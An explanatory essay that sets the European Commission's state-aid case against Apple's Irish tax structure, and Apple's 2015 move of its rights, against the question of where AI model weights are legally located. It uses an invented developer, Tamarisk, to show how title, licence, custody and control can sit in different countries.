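# Apple's Irish structure and AI model weights: can a model be governed separately from its developer?

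## What does it mean to say where a model is?

A company can hold the rights to an asset in one country while the people who create it work in another. Apple did this for decades. Its engineers designed products in the United States, and Irish companies in the group held the rights to much of the profit. AI developers own an asset that is easier to move than a product design: a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training. Governments now regulate AI models through safety laws and export controls. The developer, the weights and the customers may all be in different countries, so a developer might hope to avoid a rule by rearranging who owns what, and where. Whether that works depends on what the rule applies to and on what "where" means for a model, which has no single location.

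### Weights and training IP

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to releasing advanced models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises parts of its input. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) paraphrases a line of a weights file: matrix number 5 in layer 3 should contain the values 0.1, 1.2 and so on. A large model has billions of these values, which a training program sets by processing a vast amount of data.

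To run the file, a computer also needs the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and software. The three together are the working model. The software is the easiest part to replace because many programs can load and run the same released weights, as Henderson and Lemley point out.

Training IP is the code, data, methods and know-how used to produce the model, whether or not a formal right protects any of it. Someone who downloads an "open-weight" model, one whose developer publishes the weights, normally has almost none of the training IP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that Meta's Llama models come with the code for running them but not the code for training them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that outside researchers often also lack the training data, the decisions about what to keep in it, the procedures for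 training on human feedback and the set-up of the computers.

Someone with only the weights can still run the model and alter it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, requires no knowledge of how the original builders made it. The training IP matters much more for building the model's successor.

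Commercial contracts can already separate a model from the methods used to develop it. OpenAI (2025) described an agreement that gave Microsoft rights to both, with different end dates. Microsoft's rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, were to end by 2030 at the latest, while its rights to models and products ran through 2032. Models meant only for internal use or research counted as research, but otherwise weights, architecture and fine-tuning code did not. The same kind of file could therefore count as research or not, depending on what OpenAI planned to do with it.

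### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Tamarisk has arranged itself as follows.

| Part of the business | Place |
| --- | --- |
| Parent company, Tamarisk Inc. | Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco |
| Researchers and engineers | California |
| Legal title to the weights | Tamarisk Ireland, a subsidiary in Dublin |
| Training cluster | Texas |
| Copies that answer customers' requests | Texas, Sweden and Singapore |
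| Customers | Worldwide, over the internet |

Apart from the Irish subsidiary, little of this is unusual. Even the first row is ordinary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public.

Each row is a fair answer to where Tamarisk's model is, but the rows are not all the same kind of fact. The training cluster is where the model was trained, and by the time customers use the model, the machines in Texas may be training something else. The stored copies are where the model is now, and there can be any number of them. AWS's *Fulfill prerequisites to copy models* suggests that copying a model to another region on Amazon's cloud is routine, and that an administrator can limit which regions it may be copied to.

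Customers never receive the model. When a customer in Brazil types a question, a copy in Texas computes the answer, and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the weights of a model offered in this way never leave the developer's servers. The location of the users therefore shows who benefits from the model or suffers from it, not where the file is.

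### Title, licence, custody and control

Legal title is ownership of an asset in law, and a contract can transfer it without moving the asset. Tamarisk Inc. could sign the weights over to Tamarisk Ireland, and every copy would stay on the same disk. Conversely, sending a copy to Singapore does not make anyone there its owner.

A licence is permission to use what someone else owns. If Tamarisk Ireland holds the title, the Californian parent needs a licence from it before it can sell access to its own engineers' work. Licences can change substantially without the technology moving. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's previously exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products would become non-exclusive.

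Custody is actual possession of a copy of the weights, with the ability to run or copy it. The company with custody often does not have title to the weights. Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from several developers, keeps each developer's models in a separate account in Amazon's cloud. The developers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. If Tamarisk's Singapore copy is in such an account, an Irish company owns it, an American cloud company has custody of it, and its Californian developer cannot access it.

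A model can also be located by who has practical control over it, meaning the power to change it, restrict it or switch it off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality and, as Rozenshtein recounts, withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The order took effect without any transfer of ownership or movement of files because people at the developer could turn the service off.

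A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control. Meta first sent copyright takedown requests to unofficial sites hosting Llama, but Henderson and Lemley report that it stopped as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

Control of the company is a further layer, and it need not follow share ownership. At Anthropic, a trust with no economic stake generally elects the majority of the board, while a single share belonging to the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole. A rule aimed at "whoever controls the developer" would have to specify which kind of control counts.

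### What rights can exist in weights

Tamarisk Ireland's legal title depends on the rights behind it, and no single right covers an AI system. According to Chambers' practitioner guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), copyright protects code, patents protect eligible systems and methods, and trade secret law protects weights and datasets. Dreyfus, a French law firm, takes a similar view in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), which describes trade secret law as the most coherent tool for protecting a proprietary model.

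Copyright in the weights themselves is doubtful. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons under US law. Copyright requires a human author, and although trainers choose the data and methods, an automated process sets the individual values. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is arguably all that weights are.

Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, though hardly anyone can read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights translate no human text. That seems right as a description of training, but no court has settled the point. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters amounts to authorship. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*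 (2026) still found no settled precedent. It considers protection unlikely, but it relies on an article by Henderson and Lemley for that view, so it adds little independent support.

European law has a separate database right, which protects collections arranged in a systematic or methodical way. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* doubts that weights are arranged in this way. Software can find any given value in the file, but the value means nothing to a person. Later European case law, however, has taken a broader view of what counts as a database.

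Contracts fill some of the gap. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that open-weight licences may limit commercial use or the volume of use, and that some forbid using the model to train a competitor. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. People regularly re-upload models with the licence terms altered or missing, and whoever downloads those copies may not have agreed to any terms.

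That leaves trade secrets, the main protection for weights that a developer keeps to itself. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that in US law a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The federal statute defines "owner" broadly. The definition, quoted in Law360's *Untangling the Legal Complexities of Trade Secrets and AI* (2024), includes both a person with rightful title to the secret and a person with a licence in it. Under that wording, both Tamarisk companies could count as owners of the same weights.

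Nolan and Fitzgerald explain in *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* that the protection works only against "improper means" such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. A rival that trains a similar model by its own efforts does nothing wrong. Distillation is harder to classify. Someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, gaining some of the first model's capabilities without ever having custody of its weights.

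### Why a secret file differs from a patent

An inventor discloses an invention publicly in a patent, and in return a state grants the right, within its territory and for a limited time, to stop others from using it. Competitors can read the patent, but reading it doesn't give them permission to use the invention. Nearly all of the patent's value therefore lies in the legal title, and two companies in the same group can move that value across a border by signing a document.

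The position is almost the opposite for weights, because the legal rights are thin and the value comes mostly from nobody else having the file. A patent would require publication, which would destroy that secrecy. Anyone who gets a copy and has enough computing power can run the model, even though the owner still has the original. *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic delayed training a new model to strengthen its defences against theft of weights.

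Suppose someone steals Tamarisk's weights from the server in Singapore. Tamarisk Ireland still has its title and can sue the thief if it can find them, but the title has lost much of its value. Even before any theft, the Irish company's right, unlike a patent, depends on reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. Security engineers in California and a cloud provider's staff in Singapore carry out those measures.

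### Connecting factors

A connecting factor is the fact that brings a person, thing or act under a country's law. Suppose several countries require developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Even if the duty is worded identically in each country, it may apply to different companies because each country has chosen a different connecting factor.

Laws have traditionally applied by territory. A territorial rule covers things and acts inside a country or state, so Sweden could regulate the copy stored there, and Texas could regulate the training done there. A file with copies in three countries is in three territories at once. Territory is also the usual starting point in copyright disputes over training data, where EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) interprets it as pointing to the law of the country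 where the training took place.

A rule can instead follow nationality, which for a company usually means the place of incorporation and sometimes the headquarters. An Irish rule of this type would bind Tamarisk Ireland even if it had no engineers or servers. A government that distrusts such arrangements can add a look-through rule, which treats a subsidiary according to its parent, headquarters or affiliates. For individuals, the rule follows citizenship or residence. Governments can also combine factors. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds both territory and citizenship in the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered sending the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals inside it. The citizenship provision would cover release to a Singaporean engineer in San Francisco.

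A thing originates in a country if it, or some part that went into it, came from there. Moving or selling the thing doesn't change its origin. Tamarisk's copy in Singapore is still the product of a cluster in Texas, whoever owns it now.

Under an effects rule, a government claims authority over conduct abroad because the harm occurs at home. If someone uses the Texan copy to attack a hospital in Portugal, an effects rule could let Portugal act against people who have never been there. A market-access rule is more predictable because it sets a condition for doing business with local customers, which the developer can read in advance. The two can overlap, as when companies train models abroad and then offer the outputs to British users. Shemtov's *Against Extraterritorial Reach* describes the United Kingdom's choice in that case about whether to apply British copyright rules to the foreign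 training at all.

For a developer trying to avoid a rule, these factors differ mainly in how hard they are to change. Tamarisk can move title with a signature and a copy with a file transfer. Moving several hundred researchers is slow, and some will refuse to go. Origin is fixed once training ends, so Tamarisk would have to train again somewhere else. A market-access rule stops applying if Tamarisk leaves the market, but leaving may cost more than the tests.

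The connecting factor is separate from the regulatory target, which Wang and colleagues define as the specific entity that a regulation is designed to govern. They argue that general-purpose models make poor targets because one model has too many uses for a single rule to fit them all. A law might target the model but apply through the developer's place of incorporation, or target a harmful use and apply through the market. Calling a law an "AI law" doesn't identify its target or its connecting factor. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems, and that almost 150 became law. For each law, whether it concerns tax, exports or safety, we need to ask which connecting factor it uses and whether a company like Tamarisk could change that fact without changing much else.

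## How did Apple book its profits in Ireland?

Until 2014 Apple booked much of the profit from its sales outside the Americas in two Irish companies that were tax resident nowhere. Tax residence is the main link between a company and a country in tax law, and it determines which country may tax the company as its own. Some countries base it on where a company is incorporated, others on where its managers run it.

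A contract with the American parent gave these companies rights to Apple's technology. Without it, the profit would have belonged to the parent in California. The companies were also not tax resident in Ireland. If they had been, Ireland would have taxed everything they earned worldwide. Finally, two rulings from the Irish tax authority limited how much of their profit Ireland would tax. Without the rulings, Ireland might have claimed the profit anyway, because nearly all of the companies' staff worked there.

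### The companies and the contract

Much of what is publicly known about the structure comes from *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1283* (2017), the full text of the European Commission's finding against Ireland. Apple Inc., the American parent, owned Apple Operations International, which owned Apple Operations Europe (AOE), which owned Apple Sales International (ASI). All three subsidiaries were Irish companies.

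AOE assembled desktops and laptops in Ireland. ASI bought finished products from manufacturers and sold them across Europe, the Middle East, India, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. ASI was much larger, with turnover of $47.3 billion in 2011 compared with AOE's $519 million. A phone sold in Paris or Madrid counted as a sale by ASI, which declared no taxable presence in the European, Middle Eastern and African countries where it sold goods.

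The contract was a cost-sharing agreement, in which group companies share development costs and each receives rights to the results in its own territory. Apple Inc. and AOE signed it in December 1980, ASI joined in 1999, and by 2013 the parties had amended it 16 times. Apple Inc. had the right to make and sell Apple products in North and South America, and ASI and AOE had that right everywhere else. AOE paid nothing for the technology that already existed in 1980.

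The companies divided later development costs in proportion to sales. In 2012 about 45% of Apple's sales were in the Americas, so Apple Inc. paid 45% of the costs and the Irish companies paid 55%. In 2011 ASI's share was $2.2 billion of the $3.9 billion total. But Apple told the Commission that Apple Inc.'s employees in the United States did almost all of the research and development, and that the Irish staff only tested products and adapted them for local markets.

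Legal title to the intellectual property also stayed in the United States. ASI and AOE had licences and what the Commission called beneficial ownership, meaning that they were entitled to the technology's economic benefit within their territory. Tamarisk, the invented AI developer whose Irish subsidiary owns its weights, has therefore gone further than Apple, which moved the profit without transferring legal title.

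An iPhone sells for far more than it costs to make and ship. Once ASI had the rights for its territory and had paid its share of the development costs, it could keep that margin.

### A company resident nowhere

Ireland normally taxed companies incorporated there on their worldwide profit. Before 2015, it made an exception for companies that traded in Ireland but were run from abroad, if their ultimate owner was resident in a country that had a tax treaty with Ireland. Apple Inc. was resident in the United States, so ASI and AOE qualified. Irish law did not require them to be resident anywhere else.

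The United States decides a company's tax residence by its place of incorporation, so it regarded ASI and AOE, which were incorporated elsewhere, as foreign. Ireland regarded them as managed in the United States. The Commission described them as "stateless" for tax residency purposes. ASI wrote in its accounts for 2012, "The company is not tax resident in any jurisdiction."

Ireland could still tax a non-resident company on the profit it made through an Irish branch. A branch is the part of a company that does business in a particular country, and it is not a separate legal entity. For tax purposes ASI therefore had two parts, the Irish branch and a "head office", which was the rest of the company. In September 2011 the branch had the equivalent of 1,660 full-time employees. The head office had no employees or premises and was not in any country.

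It did have a board, which consisted of three directors and a secretary when the Commission examined it. Three of the four worked for Apple Inc. in the United States, and the fourth worked for a different Apple company in Ireland. From January 2009 to September 2011, the directors mostly dealt with bank accounts, dividends, appointments and annual accounts.

The Commission searched both companies' board minutes from 1980 to 2015 for evidence that the directors had managed Apple's intellectual property. It found no mention of intellectual property until August 2013, two months after it started asking Ireland about tax rulings. The first mention of the cost-sharing agreement came in August 2014, more than 33 years after AOE signed it.

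Some of the paperwork was also hard to reconcile with a separate head office. In 2008 ASI agreed to pay Apple Inc. for marketing services, and Ireland told the Commission that these costs belonged to ASI's head office. But the contract did not mention a head office, and it gave ASI's address as Cork.

### The 1991 and 2007 rulings

ASI's profit had to be divided between the branch, which Ireland could tax, and the head office, which it could not. The Irish statute contained no method for this. Apple's tax adviser proposed one, and Irish Revenue, the tax authority, accepted it in a ruling of 29 January 1991.

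Under this ruling, the taxable profit of ASI's branch was 12.5% of its operating costs, excluding goods bought for resale. For AOE's branch, it was 65% of operating costs up to a threshold of between $60 million and $70 million, and 20% of costs above that. The public version of the decision gives some figures only as ranges. If AOE's branch made less profit than the formula produced, Ireland would tax the lower amount.

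If ASI's branch had operating costs of $100 million in a year, its taxable profit would be $12.5 million. If Apple's sales then doubled and the same staff could handle them, the branch's taxable profit would stay the same, and all of the extra profit would go to the head office. Under this formula, the branch earned its costs plus a margin, as a contractor might, and the head office received the rest.

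Irish Revenue's notes of the meetings read like a negotiation. Apple's adviser mentioned that Apple was the largest employer in the Cork area, with 1,000 direct employees. The Irish branch's accounts for 1989 showed a profit of about $270 million, and the adviser offered to attribute $30 million to $40 million a year to manufacturing in Ireland. When officials asked what this figure was based on, the adviser admitted that it had "no scientific basis". The officials later accepted the lower rate above the threshold to avoid discouraging Apple from expanding in Ireland. Ireland maintains that it was looking for an appropriate way to allocate profit, not bargaining over an amount of tax.

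The adviser proposed new terms on 16 May 2007, and Irish Revenue accepted all of them a week later. ASI's taxable profit became a percentage (between 10% and 15%) of its branch's operating costs, excluding material costs and charges from other Apple companies. AOE's branch had a similar formula, plus a small percentage of turnover for the manufacturing know-how it had built up. Neither side explained the percentages in its letter. The 2007 ruling applied until the end of Apple's financial year in September 2014.

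### From $22 billion of profit to $10 million of tax

The Commission published these figures from ASI's accounts. The last row is the tax divided by the profit.

| ASI | 2003 | 2007 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turnover | $1.68 billion | $6.95 billion | $47.28 billion |
| Profit before tax | $165 million | $1.84 billion | $22.13 billion |
| Tax declared | $2.1 million | $8.9 million | $9.9 million |
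| Tax as a share of profit | 1.3% | 0.48% | 0.045% |

Ireland taxed trading profit at 12.5%. At that rate, the tax on all of ASI's 2011 profit would have been about $2.77 billion. ASI declared $9.9 million in tax, which at 12.5% corresponds to a taxable profit of about $79 million. The actual taxable profit was probably a little lower, because Ireland taxed some interest income at 25%. The remaining profit, about $22.05 billion or more than 99.6% of the total, was allocated on paper to the head office and was outside Irish tax.

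The table also shows that ASI's profit grew about 134-fold between 2003 and 2011, while the tax it declared grew less than fivefold, because its taxable profit followed its costs and not its sales. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, calculated that Apple's effective tax rate on its European profits had fallen from 1% in 2003 to 0.005% in 2014, according to Taxation's *Ireland gave illegal state aid to Apple worth €13bn* (2016).

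ASI paid much of its profit to AOE as dividends, and AOE passed the money up to Apple Operations International. AOE's profit before tax in 2011 was $6.3 billion, although its own operations made only $49 million.

### The Commission's case

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held hearings on Apple's taxes in May 2013 and found that Apple's main Irish companies were tax resident in no country. The European Commission had not known about the two rulings before then, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024). The Commission wrote to Ireland in June 2013 and opened a formal investigation a year later.

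EU countries set their own corporate taxes, so the Commission could not simply decide that Apple should pay more. But it does enforce the EU's state aid rules, which generally forbid governments to favour particular companies in a way that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. A tax reduction can be state aid, so the Commission had to show that the rulings gave ASI and AOE a lower tax bill than the ordinary Irish rules would have.

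On 30 August 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland's tax rulings had given Apple unlawful state aid. It relied on the arm's length principle, under which the parts of a group should deal with each other on terms that independent companies would accept. The Commission argued that an independent business in the position of the Irish branch of Apple Sales International (ASI) would not have handed nearly all of the profit to a head office that did nothing. The rulings depended on the assumption that the intellectual property licences belonged outside Ireland, which Irish Revenue had never checked. As a fallback, the Commission argued that the cost-based formulas were wrong even if the licences did belong to the head office.

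Ireland had to recover up to €13 billion plus interest for the years 2003 to 2014. The period starts in 2003 because the European Commission could go back only ten years from its first request for information. The bill was so large because the Commission treated almost all of ASI's profit as Irish. The profits in ASI's accounts for those years add up to about $134 billion, using midpoints where the published version gives only ranges. Tax on that at 12.5% is nearly $17 billion, or roughly €13 billion at the exchange rates of the time.

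Ireland did not want the money and went to court alongside Apple to defend the tax rulings. More than a year after the decision, it had recovered nothing, and the Commission referred Ireland to the EU Court, as PubAffairs Bruxelles reported. The money later went into escrow while the courts decided the case.

### Apple's and Ireland's argument

Apple and Ireland argued that the profit came from work done in the United States. Most of Apple's engineers worked there, as did the executives who chose which products to develop and how to market them. The Irish branches handled procurement, logistics, customer support and some assembly. Apple said that none of their employees made decisions about using its technology. In an opinion that Ireland submitted, John D. Cooke pointed out that Apple's selling the iPhone from Cork is not the reason people queue overnight for a new one.

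Ireland also argued that it could legally tax a non-resident company only on profit from Irish activities, so Irish Revenue only had to determine what the branch did and what that work was worth. If other countries did not tax the rest, Ireland said, the cause was a mismatch between national tax systems and not a favour to Apple. Apple also said that the United States would eventually tax the remaining profit. In September 2015, Apple's foreign subsidiaries held $186.9 billion in cash and securities, most of it profit that the European Commission said had not yet been taxed.

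Apple and Ireland both supported this defence with expert studies. The accounting firm PwC, working for Ireland, compared the branches with independent companies doing similar work. It found that ASI's branch earned more than the bottom quarter of them and AOE's branch earned more than the median. The studies are reasonable evidence of what a routine distributor or assembler should earn, but they do not settle the main point in dispute, which was whether ASI's branch should count as a routine distributor with no claim to the licences. They also could not have influenced the rulings, because Apple and Ireland produced them only after the investigation had begun.

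Ireland and the two companies challenged the decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, which annulled it on 15 July 2020. According to the Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, the General Court thought the Commission had assigned the licences to the branch by elimination, because the head office had no staff, when Irish law required evidence of what the branch had actually done.

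The General Court largely agreed with Apple on the facts. It described the branches' work as support and noted that executives at Apple's headquarters in Cupertino, California, made the strategic decisions. It accepted that only one of the thousands of people who worked on quality control worldwide was in Ireland. The court found the tax rulings incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, but held that a tax authority's poor reasoning did not prove that the companies had paid too little.

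### Why the profit still went to the Irish branches

On 10 September 2024, in case C-465/20 P, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and upheld the Commission's decision. The General Court's main error was to compare the work of the Irish branches with the work of Apple Inc., a separate company, when the task was to divide ASI's profit between the parts of ASI, and AOE's profit between the parts of AOE. Ireland and Apple accepted that the work of a separate company was irrelevant to this division, but denied that the General Court had relied on it.

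If ASI made $100 of profit on a phone, Irish tax law required that profit to be attributed to the part of ASI that had earned it. The two candidates were the branch, which bought and sold the products and ran the repair service, and the head office, which had no staff and no record of managing the licences. The profit could not be attributed to the engineers in California, because they worked for Apple Inc. and ASI had already paid for its share of their work under the cost-sharing agreement.

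If ASI had paid too little for the Californian work, the obvious correction would have been a larger payment to Apple Inc. This would have moved profit to the United States without giving the head office a better claim to it.

Apple's own contract therefore weakened its case. The Court of Justice said that Apple Inc.'s role had to be ignored solely because the group had decided to transfer the costs and risks of its intellectual property to ASI and AOE. Apple could not rely on the separation between the companies to keep the profit out of the United States and then disregard that separation to keep the profit out of Ireland.

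The judges also objected to Ireland's reading of its own statute. If profits from intellectual property always went to the part of the company that formally held the rights, a non-resident company's profits from intellectual property would always go to its head office. That office is by definition outside Ireland, so Ireland could never tax those profits.

As for the head office, the General Court had held that a lack of detail in the board minutes did not mean that the boards had taken no decisions about the licences. The Court of Justice thought this placed too heavy a burden on the Commission, which had asked for all the minutes and read them. The General Court had also relied on powers of attorney authorising Apple executives to sign contracts for ASI, but these were inadmissible because Apple had not supplied them during the investigation.

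The result is a strange account of where Apple's value came from, since hardly anyone would say that the staff in Cork were responsible for $22 billion of profit in 2011. The Court did not need to say so. It had to compare the branch with the head office, and on the available evidence the head office had done almost nothing. This was a substance test, a rule based on who does the work, whatever the contracts say. But the Court applied it only within each Irish company, and took the contracts between ASI and Apple Inc. as given.

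Arthur Cox's *The CJEU draws a line under the Apple State aid saga* (2024) notes that there was no referral back to the General Court and no further appeal. *Your Homework Will Be Graded* (Anderson, Baeten and colleagues, 2024) puts the recovery at about €14.1 billion including interest, while Cleary Gottlieb's *Commission v. Ireland and Others (C-465/20 P)* (2024) gives €14.3 billion. The escrow account held almost €13.8 billion at the end of 2023, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court ruling paves way for Apple to pay Ireland* (2024).

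### What remained legal

The judgment concerned two rulings for two companies. Ireland had argued that its rules for taxing non-resident companies were older than its EU membership, which would have protected them from a recovery order. The Court of Justice held that the aid consisted of the rulings, not those rules. Apple also could not rely on Irish Revenue's approval, because Ireland had never notified the rulings to the Commission, and a company cannot normally expect to keep aid that was not notified.

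The Court did not forbid companies to hold intellectual property rights offshore, and it left in place both the cost-sharing agreement and ASI's practice of recording its sales in Ireland. The European Commission had said in 2016 that the recording of sales in Ireland was outside state-aid control, although other countries could claim tax on the same profits under their own laws, which would reduce Ireland's share. Italy had already done so for 2009 to 2012, after its tax authority found that ASI had a taxable presence there.

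EU countries also remain free to define taxable income, as Eubelius' *The Apple judgment* (2024) emphasises. Ireland's mistake was to misapply its own tax law. The arm's length principle entered the case through Irish law. The General Court rejected the Commission's argument that EU law imposed the principle on every member state. Ireland and Apple did not cross-appeal against the General Court's view that Irish law called for an arm's length comparison, so the Court of Justice treated that point as settled.

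A company with a similar contract could therefore get a different result if its head office had staff who managed the licences, or if it were resident in a country with a low tax rate. Apple had given up the old structure before the Commission reached its decision. From January 2015 Ireland no longer allowed a company incorporated there to be resident nowhere for tax, and Apple reorganised its Irish companies in response.

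## What changed when Apple moved its intellectual property in 2015?

When Ireland's new residence rule took effect in January 2015, Apple needed a different company to hold the rights that had earned Apple Sales International (ASI) most of its profit. The rights appear to have gone to another of Apple's Irish companies that was tax resident in Ireland, but Apple declined to say whether they had. Such a transfer would help to explain why Ireland's GDP grew by about a quarter that year while Apple's Irish tax bill barely changed.

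### Moving the parent or moving the rights

The best-known way for an American group to take its foreign profits out of US tax was a corporate inversion. In *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions*, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) defines this as a merger after which US tax law treats the company as foreign, although its original shareholders still own more than half of it. Because US tax residence depends on where a company is incorporated, the group needs a foreign parent, but its executives can stay where they are. Among the profitable companies CBO studied that inverted between 1994 and 2014, worldwide tax expense fell on average from 29% of earnings the year before inverting to 18% the year after.

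Apple Inc. remained the American parent in 2015, so Apple did not invert in this sense. Some commentators call what it did a hybrid inversion, in which a group moves its intellectual property to a low-tax country while the parent stays at home. The term is not a legal category, and it is imprecise about what moved, because Apple Inc. had always kept legal title to the technology. The right to profit from that technology outside the Americas moved from one company incorporated in Ireland to another.

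Apple had less to gain from an ordinary inversion than the CBO averages might suggest. At the time, an American group could defer US tax on most foreign profit until it brought the money home, and Apple already kept most of its foreign profit in its Irish companies.

### The Jersey step

Ireland announced in October 2013 that it would end statelessness. In March 2014 Apple's lawyers at Baker McKenzie sent 14 questions to Appleby, a law firm with offices in Jersey, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and other low-tax territories. They asked whether an Irish company could carry out management activities in these territories without paying local tax, and whether the law was likely to change for the worse. The questionnaire was among the leaked files behind *Leaked Documents Expose Secret Tale of Apple's Offshore Island Hop*, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

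Apple chose Jersey, which charges most companies no tax on their profits. By the end of 2014 ASI and Apple Operations International, the holding company, were tax resident there. Ireland was about to require companies incorporated in Ireland to be tax resident there too, but it gave existing companies until the end of 2020 to comply. The third formerly stateless company, Apple Operations Europe (AOE), became tax resident in Ireland, according to an unnamed informant quoted in The Irish Times' *How Ireland may have helped Apple cut its tax bill a second time*. The same person said that ASI had been dormant since September 2014 and that Apple kept it alive only to fight the state aid case.

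The holding company's tax residence in Jersey may have made little difference to the tax on Apple's cash, although it got most of the headlines. The economist Seamus Coffey calls it a "non-story" in Economic Incentives' *What Apple did next* (2018). The United States taxed the holding company's interest at 35% as it was earned, with a credit for foreign tax. The company paid no tax in Jersey, so it owed the full 35% to the United States, whereas in Ireland it would have paid 25% there and the remaining 10% to the United States.

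Jersey residence could have mattered more for the company that sold the rights, because Jersey would not have taxed its gain on the sale. But Apple may not have needed Jersey for that either. Coffey thinks the purchase probably took place before the buyer became Irish resident. If the seller was still not resident anywhere at that point, no country would have taxed its gain.

### Deductions without tax on the seller

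A company that buys a long-lasting asset usually deducts the price from its taxable profit in instalments. Ireland calls these deductions capital allowances. Since 2009 it has given them for intangible assets such as patents and licences, even when the buyer and the seller belong to the same group.

Suppose a company in Jersey owns a licence that cost it nothing and earns €12 million a year. It sells the licence for €100 million to a sister company in Ireland, which borrows the whole price at 2% interest from a third group company, also in Jersey. The Irish company writes off the price evenly over ten years. In the first year it deducts €10 million of the price and €2 million of interest, so it has no taxable profit.

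Over the ten years, the €100 million of allowances saves the Irish company €12.5 million in tax at Ireland's 12.5% rate. If the seller had been in a country that taxed its gain at the same rate, it would have owed €12.5 million on the sale, and the group would have gained nothing except some delay. Jersey doesn't tax the seller's gain, so the group keeps the saving. The group as a whole has also spent nothing and still has the licence.

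Section 291A of the Irish tax code grants the allowance only on the part of the price that independent parties would have paid. It is hard to check what they would have paid for something like the right to sell iPhones outside the Americas, which no independent company has ever bought.

### The 80% cap

When Ireland introduced the allowance, it let companies use allowances and interest together to offset at most 80% of a year's income from the asset. The company carried any unused allowances forward. The table applies this cap to the first year of the example, in millions of euros. The first column shows what would have happened if the Irish company had owned the licence from the start.

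| | No purchase | Purchase, no cap | Purchase, 80% cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income from the licence | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deductions used | 0 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Taxable profit | 12 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Tax at 12.5% | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

With the cap, tax comes to 2.5% of the income. The law firm Maples and Calder was advertising that figure as the minimum Irish rate in January 2018, years before the global minimum tax. The advertisement appears in *Exposed* (Christensen and Clancy, 2018), a study of Apple's taxes commissioned by members of the European Parliament's left-wing GUE/NGL group.

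In September 2014 the American Chamber of Commerce in Ireland asked the government to raise the cap to 90% and exclude interest from it. The government raised the cap to 100%, starting in 2015. According to Christensen and Clancy, multinationals' claims for these allowances rose from €2.7 billion in 2014 to €28.9 billion in 2015.

Ireland restored the 80% cap in October 2017, after a report by Coffey, but only for assets bought after 11 October that year. If Apple bought its rights in late 2014 or early 2015, it could still use deductions to offset all of the income from them. The Irish finance department called the cap "simply a timing matter", because a company can still deduct the full price eventually. That is correct, but with the cap the state collects some tax every year.

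### A quarter more GDP

On 12 July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, up from its earlier estimate of 7.8%. The office's publication *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) called an increase of this size unprecedented in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Later revisions changed the figure, to 24.6% in one version, but still showed a jump. The economist Paul Krugman called the jump "leprechaun economics". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2016) reported that the changes behind the growth had not significantly increased employment.

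Much of the growth came from how national accounts define an export. Cole Frank explains in *Tax Avoidance and the Irish Balance of Payments* that the accounts record an export when goods change owner, whether or not they cross the country's border. For example, a contractor may assemble a phone in China for an Irish company that owns it throughout. If the company then sells the phone in Germany, the sale is an Irish export, although the phone was never in Ireland. When a company with many such sales becomes Irish resident, those sales become Irish exports. Frank found that Ireland's goods surplus widened by more than €15 billion a quarter from the start of 2015.

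Ireland's stock of capital assets rose by about €300 billion in 2015, mostly because companies had relocated assets that already existed. Ireland's contribution to the EU budget depends on the size of its economy, so it rose too, by €280 million according to eolas Magazine. The government also lowered its estimate of public debt for 2016 from 88% of GDP to 80%, according to MerrionStreet's *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016), although none of the debt had been repaid.

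National accounts therefore follow the residence of the company that owns the economic rights, much as corporate tax does. If Tamarisk Ireland bought its parent's model weights, Irish GDP could rise in the same way without any copy moving. Such a purchase is weak evidence of who can use the technology. Apple's engineers in California could still work with Apple's designs after the reorganisation.

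### How much of it was Apple?

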